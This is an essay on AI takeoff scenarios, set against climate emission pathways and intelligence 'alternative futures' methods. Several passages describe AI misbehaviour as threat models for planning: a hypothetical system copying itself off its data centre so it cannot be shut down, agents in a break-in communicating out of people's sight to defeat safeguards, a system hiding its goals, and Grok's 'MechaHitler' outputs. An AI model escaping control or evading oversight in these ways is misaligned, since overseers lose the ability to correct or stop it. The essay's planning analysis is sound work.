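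Readers can't fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. It acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. This is unfortunate because the dispute over takeoff speed is largely about whether bottlenecks will persist. METR found none that would prevent further acceleration, but the public doesn't know how it reached that view. The overall result didn't surprise Mowshowitz, but it did surprise others, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

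In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also examined whether Anthropic had passed a warning threshold in its own safety policy. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. People can disagree about whether a signpost has been reached even when a company has set it in advance.

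### What 2026 did to "progress stalls"

Hobbs and colleagues called all four of their OECD paths plausible on evidence up to October 2025. In the "progress stalls" path, AI in mid-2030 can complete software tasks of about 4 hours with a 50% success rate, double the length it could manage when they did the analysis. By February 2026, the month their paper came out, METR's estimate had already reached 12 hours, according to the Government Office for Science. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were still improving quickly at the skills AI research needs, and that this progress was becoming harder to measure.

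The stall described in the paper didn't happen for software, and the other paths look slow too. If progress continues at its past rate, the OECD's figure for mid-2030 is 24 days, or 576 hours. Getting there from 2 hours takes about eight doublings, one every seven months, so AI would reach 12 hours around April 2027. Even on the accelerating path, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it wouldn't reach 12 hours until early 2027. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tests, but software progress appears to have passed all four paths by the time the paper came out.

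It is still hard to say that Hobbs and colleagues were wrong. They said only that a stall was plausible, which was defensible in October 2025, and most of the experts they consulted expected something between slower and continued progress. They also allowed for rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau, so AI could still stall at a much higher level of capability. In one variant of the stall, AI improves at coding and mathematics but not much else, which could fit some of the gains of 2026.

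Probabilities would have made the paper easier to judge. Suppose its authors had published the odds in the second column of this invented example, and had estimated how likely a 12-hour time horizon was by the end of 2026 on each path:

| Path | Odds in October 2025 | Chance of 12 hours by the end of 2026 | Odds after the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 20% | 1% | 2% |
| Slows | 35% | 5% | 14% |
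| Continues | 35% | 15% | 43% |
| Accelerates | 10% | 50% | 41% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, scaled to add up to 100%. An official could see at once that the slower paths deserved less attention. A rival forecaster who had given more weight to acceleration could show that she had forecast better.

### What the UK office kept and moved

The Government Office for Science wrote its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 and revised it in June 2026. It kept the method and most of the uncertainties, but rewrote every scenario and all the supporting evidence. In response to peer reviewers, it separated job losses from adoption and moved limits on data and computing power from the uncertainty about who controls AI to the uncertainty about how capable AI becomes.

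The scale is also relative to the present. Slow Burn has the lowest capability score, yet in it AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. An official who compares a score of 1 in the two editions could easily miss how much more capability that score now represents.

In both slow scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, so even spectacular advances in 2027 wouldn't contradict them. The office also expects the real future to combine elements of several scenarios or move from one to another. That is sensible for testing policies, but it makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the set.

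Events could still show that the set is too narrow. In Take-Off, its fastest scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 onwards. Lifland and colleagues now give roughly even odds that this will happen at least a year earlier. If they are right, a department that tests its plans against Take-Off may think it has prepared for the extreme case when it has allowed itself too much time.

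### The price of being checkable

The dates and numbers in *AI 2027* let its authors measure their errors, but they also made the story look too fast in February and, on one central measure, too slow in November. The first British set of scenarios committed to much less. Although the office wrote it in 2023, it was still in regular demand, and departments used it from its publication in April 2025 until its revision a little over a year later. A stable set of scenarios may be more useful for planning hospital staffing than a forecast that changes every few months. But officials preparing a halt order, which has to be ready before a company automates its research, need to know quickly when the likely date changes.

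Authors can reduce both problems. If they write a single storyline, they can leave the text alone and publish current forecasts beside it, as the AI Futures Project does. If they write a set of scenarios, they can attach odds and a few dated figures to each branch. The OECD paper already has the figures, so adding odds would take little space, though some of those odds might look foolish within a year.

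Nearly all of this evidence is about pace, because alignment still has no agreed indicator like the time horizon. However, *AI 2027* predicted that chatbots in 2025 would cause no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users prompted them. Then the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of users' prompts and partly without prompting, and Lifland and Kokotajlo couldn't say how far that counted.

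A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong, and hoped that research into models' inner workings would eventually provide a measure. The evidence from 2026 makes the fast-takeoff row of the Halden grid more likely, but the minister can't determine from it which column she is in.

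## What climate science learned from its emission pathways

Climate scientists have published branching scenarios for more than 25 years, long enough to see how readers treat them over time. Thousands of research papers rely on these scenarios, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has used several generations of them in its reports.

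### From four stories to a grid

The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) set out scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. Van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues explain in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (2008) that these scenarios were built on two uncertainties: whether the world would become more global or more regional, and whether it would put economic growth or social and environmental goals first. The four combinations became scenario families called A1, A2, B1 and B2. A1, the global family that put growth first, had three variants, which relied on fossil fuels, renewables or a mixture.

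The team used six computer models to turn these stories into 40 scenarios, and declined to say how likely any of them was. It also left out policies aimed at climate change, as its terms of reference required. Each emission path came with its own story about society, so a planner who wanted to study the same warming in a different kind of society might not find a scenario for it.

The next generation, the representative concentration pathways (RCPs), left the stories out. Each RCP gives the concentration of greenhouse gases over time and is named for its radiative forcing in 2100, which is the extra energy the planet takes in, measured in watts per square metre. RCP8.5, for example, reaches 8.5 watts per square metre. The shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs) then restored the social and economic reasoning, according to *Uncertainty Quantification in Portfolio Temperature Alignment* (2024).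 The SSPs are five descriptions of society that differ in how much people cooperate, live sustainably and rely on fossil fuels.

The two form a grid, with kinds of society along one side and levels of forcing along the other. In a label such as SSP5-8.5, the first number identifies the society and the second the forcing.

The grid saves a great deal of computing because climate modellers need to run only the seven emission paths, not all 35 combinations with the five societies. Other researchers can then combine each result with any society. The grid also helps separate causes. If a port suffers more damage in a poor, divided world than in a rich one with the same rise in sea level, the difference comes from society. The UK's AI scenarios don't let readers separate the effects of pace and safety in this way, because the two change together in the faster futures.

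The method works because carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so the climate responds to the total regardless of which country emitted it. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, note that land use and air pollution have local effects, but climate models disagree about them. Some combinations of society and emissions are also hard to believe. For example, a world of hostile blocs that have abandoned climate policy is unlikely to cut its emissions to zero by 2070.

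### The dispute over probabilities

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider had urged the IPCC's team to estimate how likely its scenarios were. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), he argued that policy analysts needed these probabilities to judge how serious the danger was, and would otherwise have to estimate them themselves. He thought experts' estimates, though subjective, would be better than those of less expert users.

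Two members of the team, Grübler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the possible outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. They argued that societies differ fundamentally from the systems natural scientists study, and that made-up probabilities would only hide how little researchers knew. Schneider's side answered that natural scientists also have to estimate probabilities for things they can't measure.

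His prediction about users came true almost at once. In the same year, Wigley and Raper needed probabilities for future warming and gave every scenario equal odds, as van Vuuren and colleagues report. With equal odds, the probability of the A1 world depends on how the scenarios are counted. It is 50% if the three A1 variants are counted separately alongside A2, B1 and B2, but 25% if only the four families are counted. Ho, Budescu and Bosetti later asked experts to judge the likelihoods and reported the results in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (2019).

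The IPCC nevertheless kept to its position. In its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), it defined scenarios as descriptions that don't ascribe likelihoods.

Publishing probabilities might not have settled much either. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) warn in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* that officials tend to believe whichever expert probabilities suit their values and priorities. They suggest starting with a plan and working out how likely an outcome would have to be for another plan to be better, as in the Halden example, where the threshold was 44%. Officials can then argue about whether the true probability is above or below the threshold, which is easier than agreeing on the probability itself.

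In 2008 van Vuuren and colleagues tried a compromise by estimating probabilities within each of the four stories but not for the stories themselves. Economic growth over a century is very hard to predict, but assuming rapid globalisation narrows the range. Across all the stories, they found that the world could emit between 800 and 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon during the century without climate policy. The probabilities within each story are like conditional forecasts attached to a scenario's branches. They answer only half of Schneider's complaint, since a minister still has to decide how seriously to take each story.

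### Why detailed stories can narrow the range

Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, expects people who use a few detailed scenarios to become overconfident and to underestimate the range of possible outcomes, even though scenarios are meant to prevent both. His reasoning is that each added detail makes a scenario seem more probable and makes other routes to the same result harder to imagine. He made this case with David Keith in 2008 and summarises it in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*.

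Morgan attributes the effect of added detail to availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. He also cites his student Lynn Kaack, whose prediction intervals for the US government's coal forecasts were considerably wider than the range covered by the government's own scenarios. In *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, Morgan describes how American officials kept bringing forward the year in which they expected China's energy use to overtake that of the US, and it happened even sooner than they had forecast. These cases show that official ranges were too narrow, but not that detailed stories were the cause.

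Morgan also clears up a confusion in the dispute over odds. A scenario traces one exact line through the possible values of population, income and emissions, and the probability of any exact line is zero. It therefore makes sense to ask how likely emissions are to exceed a given level in 2100, but not how likely the exact path of SSP5-8.5 is. Similarly, Halden's author can give odds that takeoff lasts less than a year without giving odds for her plot.

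He recommends bounding analysis instead. Analysts list every development that could make a quantity very high and every one that could make it very low, and others then criticise and extend the lists. For takeoff speed, the high list might include cheaper experiments and the low list a shortage of chips. This would probably produce a wider range than four stories, but a minister could not use it for a rehearsal.

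### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 shows that readers can mistake a branch for the default when it has no stated probability. According to PCIC (2021), a Canadian climate research consortium, modellers developed it as a high-emissions scenario, but scientific and popular writers widely described it as business as usual.

Several things probably encouraged this. The earliest emission scenarios had been business-as-usual projections with simple variations, so readers were used to looking for one, and they couldn't tell from a name like "RCP8.5" what kind of scenario it was. Modellers also had a good scientific reason to favour the highest pathway, because strong warming stands out more clearly from natural variation. *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme events* (2022) reports that many large sets of climate simulations covered only that pathway.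 Anyone studying floods or heatwaves with those simulations had to use the extreme case.

In the *Nature* commentary *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) called on people to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome and argued that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy. In an earlier article, Hausfather had put the likely warming under business as usual at about 3°C, compared with the commonly cited 3–5°C.

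Some climate scientists objected. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, pointed out that a newspaper column dismissing the need for rapid emission cuts relied heavily on Hausfather's earlier article. That is a fair complaint about the column, but whether 3°C of warming calls for rapid cuts is a separate question from whether 5°C is likely. Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual", as the IPCC had already suggested, but thought the change wasn't very substantive.

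The most direct defence came in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). It reported that the pathway's total emissions were within 1% of the historical total, and that RCP8.5 was also the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. The first finding is weak evidence about 2100, because pathways that end far apart start close together. Suppose one path stays at 40 billion tonnes a year and another grows from there by 2% a year:

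| Time since the start | Total on the flat path (billion tonnes) | Total on the growing path (billion tonnes) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 200 | 212 | 6% |
| 80 years | 3,200 | 7,900 | 147% |

Leggett and Logan had already told the US Congress in *Are Carbon Dioxide Emissions Rising More Rapidly Than Expected?* (2008) that short-term comparisons with the IPCC's scenarios "miss the mark". The claim about mid-century is more relevant, but it depends on how much emissions fall under policies that governments have only just begun to carry out.

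An unlikely pathway can still be the right one to study. *Global-Change Scenarios*, an American government review, distinguishes between two kinds of user. The manager of a port has almost no influence on global emissions, so she can reasonably leave out very high pathways if she expects governments to act before the world reaches them. Officials deciding whether to cut emissions can't leave them out, because they would contradict themselves if they assumed strict policies, saw only moderate warming and concluded that they didn't need strict policies. A minister would make the same mistake if she decided against halting Halden's work because a forecast of low risk had assumed that she would halt it.

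It was reasonable to use RCP8.5, the highest emission pathway, as a stress test but not as a forecast. Many readers treated it as the expected outcome, although planners often worry that readers will do this with the middle scenario. Without stated odds, readers can default to a branch because it has the most data or the most striking results.

### What the newest scenarios do with the high end

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) coordinates climate modelling groups around the world so that they all run the same scenarios. Its seventh round, CMIP7, has a new set, which Van Vuuren and colleagues published in April 2026 after a public review that began in January 2025. They named the scenarios after what happens to emissions:

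| Scenario | Emissions |
|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, after governments roll back climate policy |
| High-to-Low | Follow a similar path to about mid-century, then fall to net zero CO2 by 2100 |
| Medium | Continue under the policies in force in 2025 |
| Medium-to-Low | Follow Medium until 2040, then fall to net zero CO2 by 2100 |
| Low | Fall fast enough that warming is likely to stay below 2°C |
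| Very Low | Fall fast enough to bring warming to 1.5°C by 2100 after the smallest plausible overshoot |
| Low-to-Negative | Fall later, then go below zero to bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 |

The High and High-to-Low emission pathways diverge at a decision, as the two endings of *AI 2027* do, but the climate set also includes five other pathways.

The team judged that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible" because renewable energy is cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have been lower. It also says that the High scenario isn't business as usual, and that even the Medium scenario shouldn't be read as the most likely path. *GCMagicc v1* (2026) calculates that the older scenarios covered 1.2–6.1°C of warming by 2081–2100, while the new ones cover 1.2–4.2°C. According to *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the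 modelling consortium IAMC, warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 because scientists remain unsure how strongly the climate will respond.

Many of the older low-emission pathways also proved too optimistic, because they required emissions to fall during the 2020s in ways that they haven't. Preliminary estimates show warming passing 1.5°C before declining, even in the lowest new scenario.

Twenty-five years after Schneider's article, the new scenarios still have no probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that calculating them requires subjective choices that the field doesn't agree on. Yet they define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, and they expect the highest and lowest paths to be less likely than those in between. Dropping SSP5-8.5 also required some judgement of likelihood.

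In *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee*, Pielke criticises how few institutions write the scenarios. Of the 29 people who created the accompanying dataset, 16 work at one of two European institutes. The design went through several rounds of outside review, with an advisory group of about 80 people, but reviewers usually have less influence than the people who write the first draft. When a field relies on one scenario set, its research depends on what the designers of that set consider plausible.

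### One storm, followed step by step

Some climate scientists have moved in the other direction, towards single detailed stories. *Storylines* (Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues, 2018) describes a physical storyline as one chain of past or possible events that is consistent with physics, such as a storm and the flood it causes. The scientists focus on what drives the events and whether those drivers are plausible, and don't estimate the storyline's probability.

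One reason to do this is that averages can mislead. If one climate model projects that a storm track will shift north and another projects that it will shift south, the average may show hardly any change, which neither model projects.

Their main example is a flood in the Swiss Alps in October 2011. A cold front brought heavy snow, and two days later a warm front brought rain and melted the snow. Mudflows blocked roads and a tunnel. Forecasters missed the event because their models couldn't represent the air currents in one valley, where some slopes received more than three times as much rain and snow as others. Engineers later built a dyke to protect the tunnel.

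A scientist can take the weather that caused a flood and ask what would happen in a warmer climate. The air would carry more moisture, and such floods would become less common in autumn and more common in winter. The frozen ground at that time of year would make the flooding worse, but colder snow would take longer to melt. An engineer can use this exercise to decide what to check, though it doesn't give the odds of a flood.

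New York's experience before Hurricane Sandy in 2012 shows how far such stories can move people. Studies from 1995 onwards had described how particular storms would flood the subway. The city still opened a station at South Ferry in 2009, at a cost of about $550 million, without substantial flood protection. Sandy flooded it, and it didn't reopen until 2017. But the studies did shape the emergency plans. Transport staff removed signalling equipment from tunnels before the storm, and most of the subway was running again within about a week, when it might otherwise have taken a month. The warnings led to cheap preparations but not to expensive ones, which suggests that a story is more likely to get a government to draft an order halting Halden's work than to issue it.

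Shepherd and colleagues say that scientists typically use more than one storyline. The University of Reading's *Storylines of regional climate change* describes how Zappa and Shepherd identified two distant influences on European weather whose responses to warming are uncertain. Varying both responses gives a small set of storylines that branch on physical facts, much as the Halden grid branches on takeoff speed and alignment.

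AI researchers could begin with a real event too. In the break-in at Hugging Face, investigators could reconstruct how the agents had coordinated. An author could keep those events but change one condition, such as letting the agents communicate in a way people couldn't read, and then ask which safeguard would fail first. The method is more reliable in climate science because physicists understand how warmer air behaves far better than anyone understands how a much more capable agent would behave.

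### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Climate modellers disagree about a great deal. *Quantifying uncertainty about global and regional economic impacts of climate change* (2021) compares two models, one of which eventually warms by 5.3°C if carbon dioxide doubles and the other by 2.5°C. Scientists can run both models on the same emission path and compare each with measured temperatures, which lets them separate disagreement about the climate from disagreement about what people will do. According to *Model calibration using ESEm v1.0.0* (2021), uncertainty about emissions is larger than uncertainty about the climate by the end of the century.

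AI has no agreed model of this kind. Computing power is perhaps the nearest thing to a measured forcing, since analysts can count chips and estimate how fast the stock will grow. But two experts can accept the same forecast of computing power and still disagree about whether better software alone could produce an intelligence explosion. Their dispute is about how computing power turns into progress, so agreeing on the input doesn't settle it. Lempert and colleagues use the term deep uncertainty for cases where people can't agree on the model, the odds of its inputs or the values for judging the results, and the disputed questions about AI involve all three.

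An AI grid therefore has to put the disputed mechanisms on its axes, as the Halden grid does. It also can't separate society from technology as fully as climate scientists separate society from the climate. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the atmosphere whoever emits it. But a company in a race may test its systems less than one working under a treaty, so the same level of capability could be safe in one society and dangerous in the other.

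Feedback is another problem for scenarios. The CMIP7 team assumes that warming does no damage to society, so that other researchers can add the damage later without counting it twice. This makes the High scenario somewhat artificial, as the team admits, but still usable. A takeoff scenario that left out the effect of AI on AI research would omit the question in dispute.

The work would also have to be faster. The CMIP7 team first met in June 2023 and published its design almost three years later. In the previous round, emission paths that started in 2015 didn't get through the climate models until 2020, when their first five years had already passed. An AI project that took as long as CMIP7's design and began when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 would publish in early 2028, after the year in which Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher.

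## What intelligence analysts learned from alternative futures

Intelligence analysts also have to brief officials about events that haven't happened. After American agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, they began to rely much more on structured analytic techniques, step-by-step methods for organising an analyst's thinking and exposing its assumptions. According to *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation on these techniques, American law has required analysts to use them since 2004.

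The CIA's 2009 manual *A Tradecraft Primer* describes techniques that each side of the dispute over AI scenarios could draw on. Alternative futures analysis produces a set of scenarios, while "What If?" analysis starts from a single event.

### Two techniques for different readers

Alternative futures analysis has five main steps:

1. Analysts interview experts and officials and settle on a question.
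2. A group of experts lists the forces, or drivers, that could affect the answer.
3. The group picks the two drivers that seem most important and most uncertain, and gives each two opposite endpoints.
4. It crosses the two drivers to make a grid, then writes a vivid story about how each of the four futures could come about.
5. It lists signposts for each story.

Officials can then ask how their present policy would do in each future. In the Halden example, the question might be whether the government could stop the company's work in time. The experts might list takeoff speed, the accuracy of the inspectors' tests, the inspectors' legal right to enter the building, and competition from China. If they chose takeoff speed and test accuracy, the futures would range from a slow takeoff with good tests, which gives ministers years of reliable warnings, to a fast takeoff with poor tests, which gives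 them almost none. The inspectors' legal powers would then be the same in all four stories unless a writer remembered to vary them.

"What If?" analysis works backwards:

1. Analysts assume that the event has happened.
2. They choose a trigger that could have started the chain of events.
3. They work back from the event, specifying what must have happened at each stage.
4. They look for other routes to the same event.
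5. They list early signs of each route and check for them regularly.

Suppose that on 1 October 2029 Halden finds it can't shut its system down. This could be because copies are running on computers the company doesn't control. In that case, the system's files must have left the data centre without setting off an alarm. A spy could have stolen them, an employee could have sold them, or the system could have copied itself. In each case, a large amount of data might leave the building unexpectedly, and the government can watch for that without deciding how hard alignment is.

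In a "What If?" analysis, analysts commit to an ending without having to claim that it is likely, and they can describe several ways of reaching it. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* quite differently, working forwards and choosing the most likely next step.

The CIA recommends alternative futures analysis when a situation is too complex or uncertain for anyone to trust a single forecast, and when the analysts aren't attached to a particular outcome. It recommends "What If?" analysis when people are strongly convinced that something won't happen, because the exercise moves the discussion from whether it could happen to how it could happen.

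The right choice therefore depends partly on the reader. A minister who has no idea what to expect from Halden would probably learn more from the four futures. One who is sure the inspectors would catch any problem might learn more from an account of how they missed one. Her advisers should then remind her that working out how an event could happen tends to make it feel more likely.

### Five worlds for 2040

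The National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for American leaders, has used alternative futures on a much larger scale. From 1997 it published a report every four years on the next two decades. The foreword to the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* explains that the reports are for officials drawing up a national security strategy early in each administration, and that they don't offer a specific prediction. The 2021 edition, *Global Trends 2040*, has five scenarios:

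| Scenario | The world in 2040 |
|---|---|
| Renaissance of Democracies | The US and its allies lead a revival of open democracy, helped by rapid technological progress |
| A World Adrift | Major powers ignore international rules, and China is the leading state but doesn't dominate |
| Competitive Coexistence | The US and China trade heavily while competing for influence and technology |
| Separate Silos | Globalisation has broken down, and countries have retreated into economic and security blocs |
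| Tragedy and Mobilization | After a global food disaster, the EU and China lead a coalition for radical environmental reform |

The council's analysts started with trends in population, the environment, the economy and technology, then considered how those trends might affect societies, governments and relations between countries. They built the scenarios around three questions rather than on a two-by-two grid. The questions were how severe the world's shared problems become, how countries and other groups deal with one another, and what governments prioritize. In the first three scenarios, the problems worsen gradually and the rivalry between the US and China shapes events. The last two scenarios follow severe shocks.

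Even with only two answers each, the three questions would give eight combinations, so the council had to leave some out. It has no scenario in which the US leads the world through a severe shock, for example. The selection has the same weakness as the British AI set, in which very fast progress always comes with untrustworthy AI. Readers can't tell whether the council thought the missing future was impossible or preferred other stories. None of the three questions is specifically about AI.

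Little public evidence exists on whether the reports changed any decisions. Paul Pillar, a former member of the council, points out in *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* that earlier editions identified the possibility of global pandemics and increased migration. Those warnings were useful, but a list of successes doesn't show how many other warnings didn't come true, or whether any administration rewrote its strategy after reading a report.

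### How the series ended

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that she was eliminating the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the council that produced the reports. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reports that this was part of a reorganisation to cut her office from about 1,500 people to about 1,300. Gabbard also stopped the group's next report, which it had already drafted.

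The *Fact Sheet* from Gabbard's office, ODNI, accuses the group of pushing a partisan agenda that ran counter to all of the president's national security priorities. It says her team reviewed the draft and found that it violated professional standards of analysis, but it doesn't quote the draft or identify the standards. Former officials gave the *New York Times* a different explanation, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. They said the report's treatment of climate change was an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels.

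Outsiders can't judge the quality of the analysis from these accounts. One purpose of a scenario set is to show officials where their plans could fail, so a conflict with the president's priorities is not evidence of poor work. Bias is also hard to prove or disprove. Analysts choose a few futures out of many and often give no odds, so a critic can always object to the selection.

AI scenarios could easily run into the same trouble. A government that has promised to win a race with China may not welcome a branch in which winning leads to disaster. Independent groups such as the AI Futures Project don't need a minister's permission to publish, but they lack a government office's secret information and ready audience. Publishing the rules for choosing scenarios, as the Centre for Future Generations partly did, at least lets readers check whether a future was left out for a good reason.

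### What the evaluations measured

American agencies adopted structured techniques faster than they tested them. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND assessment from 2016, found that none of the agencies whose staff they interviewed was routinely measuring whether the techniques helped. The few earlier experiments had produced mixed results:

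- In a study published in 2000, a structured way of testing hypotheses markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in another.
- In 2004, researchers tested analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list every plausible explanation and look for evidence against each. It reduced the tendency to favour evidence for an existing belief, but only among people who weren't intelligence professionals.
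- Appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view they already held.

None of these experiments involved writing futures, but Tetlock's did, and the futures made forecasts less accurate. Supporters of the techniques reply that intelligence agencies use scenarios to show officials what they might face, not to predict. That is reasonable, but officials will still form some idea of how likely each future is.

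Artner and colleagues also examined 63 intelligence papers. The table shows how many visibly used any structured technique and how many of those included alternative scenarios.

| Papers reviewed | Total | Used a structured technique | Included scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 | 3 |
| National Intelligence Council papers, July 2014 | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers, 2013 | 20 | 8 | 5 |

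One of the council's papers used the "What If?" method. It described several ways a harmful event could happen and gave a strong warning, without estimating how likely the event was.

The reviewers thought that the papers using structured techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes. In many of the others, analysts assumed that current trends would continue and gave little attention to what might interrupt them. This modestly supports branching. However, the reviewers relied on their own judgement and didn't check whether the papers had proved accurate. Analysts also weren't assigned techniques at random, so those who chose to write scenarios may already have been more open to surprises or had more time. The reviewers acknowledge that the sample was too small to represent American intelligence as a whole.

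The review is more useful for showing what analysts leave out. Most of the scenario papers in the 2013 sample didn't explain where their scenarios came from, and most gave officials no concrete signs that would show which future was becoming more likely.

Some of the CIA papers were a sensible compromise between committing and branching. One, on a foreign country's prospects for democracy and stability, described the most likely path in detail and then two very different alternatives, apparently so as not to mislead officials by treating all three as equally likely. Analysts disagree about this practice, and many scenario specialists outside government worry that naming the most likely path will distract readers from the others. For a minister reading about Halden, though, knowing which path the author expects is probably worth that risk.

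In 2018 Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues made a more basic criticism. They argued that structured techniques usually aim to correct a bias in one direction without checking for the opposite error. Suppose an analyst gives 90% confidence to judgements that turn out to be right 70% of the time. After an exercise with four futures, she gives similar judgements only 50%. An evaluator who measured only whether her overconfidence had fallen would call the exercise a success, even though the analyst is now underconfident by 20 percentage points, as far off as she was before.

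Chang and his colleagues also questioned whether breaking a problem into parts makes judgements more consistent. An alternative futures workshop requires many small decisions, such as which drivers to list, which two to cross and where to put the endpoints. If groups make these decisions differently, they could produce quite different sets of futures from the same evidence. They pointed out that researchers hadn't tested whether breaking a problem down reduces random variation or adds to it.

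Later testing gave their doubts some support. Analysts newly trained in analysis of competing hypotheses were slightly less accurate on a probability task than colleagues using no set method. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then averaging across analysts, reduced the error by about 60%. The task concerned the evidence for competing explanations, so the results are not direct evidence about long-range scenarios. But the adjustment takes little effort, and it would also correct the totals of people whose probabilities for several futures add up to 158%.

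These techniques may also suit some parts of the AI debate better than others. Intelligence analysts distinguish puzzles, which someone could solve with enough information, from mysteries, which depend on events that haven't happened yet. How governments will respond to a fast takeoff is a mystery, so scenarios are a good way to explore it. Whether Halden's current system is hiding its goals is a puzzle that scenarios can't solve. Nobody has the tools to solve it yet, but money spent on better tests might provide them.

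### RAND's eight futures

RAND has since applied both approaches to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, describe eight futures that differ in how concentrated AGI development is and who gains power from it:

| Outcome | Several developers | One dominant developer |
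|---|---|---|
| The US gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| America's adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| The US and its adversaries both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The report is meant to broaden officials' thinking about the long run. The team drafted the scenarios after reviewing existing research, then revised them using 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers. The team chose futures for their impact rather than their probability, because even a small chance of an enormous loss can justify preparation. It also assumed that AGI is possible and will transform the world, so none of the eight scenarios shows AI disappointing.

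The grid has a cause on one axis and an outcome on the other, whereas both axes in the CIA's method are causes and the writers work out what follows from each combination. Fixing the outcomes in advance guarantees that officials will see victory, defeat and collapse, but it weakens Pavel and colleagues' argument that centralisation is a crucial determinant of who gains power. Each of the four outcomes appears under both levels of centralisation, so the grid can't show that centralisation decides the result, though the individual stories may show how it matters.

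Neither takeoff speed nor alignment difficulty has its own axis, so an official who wanted to know how either would change America's position would have to infer it from stories that also differ in other ways. The team acknowledges that because most of its interviewees were AI experts, the scenarios may be missing whatever those experts overlooked.

Canadian officials have worked through a set of scenarios that comes closer to the disputed questions. The Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, and a think tank called the Centre for International Governance Innovation held a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials. Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain in *AI National Security Scenarios* that the organisers built five futures for 2030 from three uncertainties: how much AI improves, how reliably people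 can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier.

Three of those futures contain superintelligence. In one, a single actor has a superintelligence it can control; in another, two or more actors do; and in the third, nobody can control it. The set therefore includes the future missing from the British set, in which AI advances very quickly and still does what its operators want.

The advice depends on how many superintelligences there are and whether anyone can control them. With a single controllable one, the main danger is global tyranny, so Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend checks that stop any chief executive, political leader or country from taking sole command. With several controllable ones, the main danger is a very fast war, which calls for arms control. If nobody could control a superintelligence, governments would need to prevent anyone from building one.

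The Canadian set also has a gap, however, because it gives officials little practice with AI systems that have modest abilities but disobey instructions. In the future where AI stalls, people control it better than they do now, and in the future with the next most capable AI, they mostly control it. Serious loss of control appears only with superintelligence.

### One crisis at a time

RAND's "Day After" exercises are closer to "What If?" analysis, since each begins with a crisis that has already happened, but the players work forwards to a response instead of back to the causes. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that the effects of AGI could be very large but are hard to specify in advance, so they expect the US government to make much of its policy in response to particular incidents. The exercises rehearse such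 incidents because doing so can show what the government would wish it had prepared.

An exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation, so it is easy to repeat with different people. Ten to 16 participants typically play senior members of the National Security Council, who advise the president. They learn about a crisis, discuss what to do, receive an update and discuss it again. Notetakers record which questions the participants need answered, which capabilities they lack and which response plans they wish someone had written.

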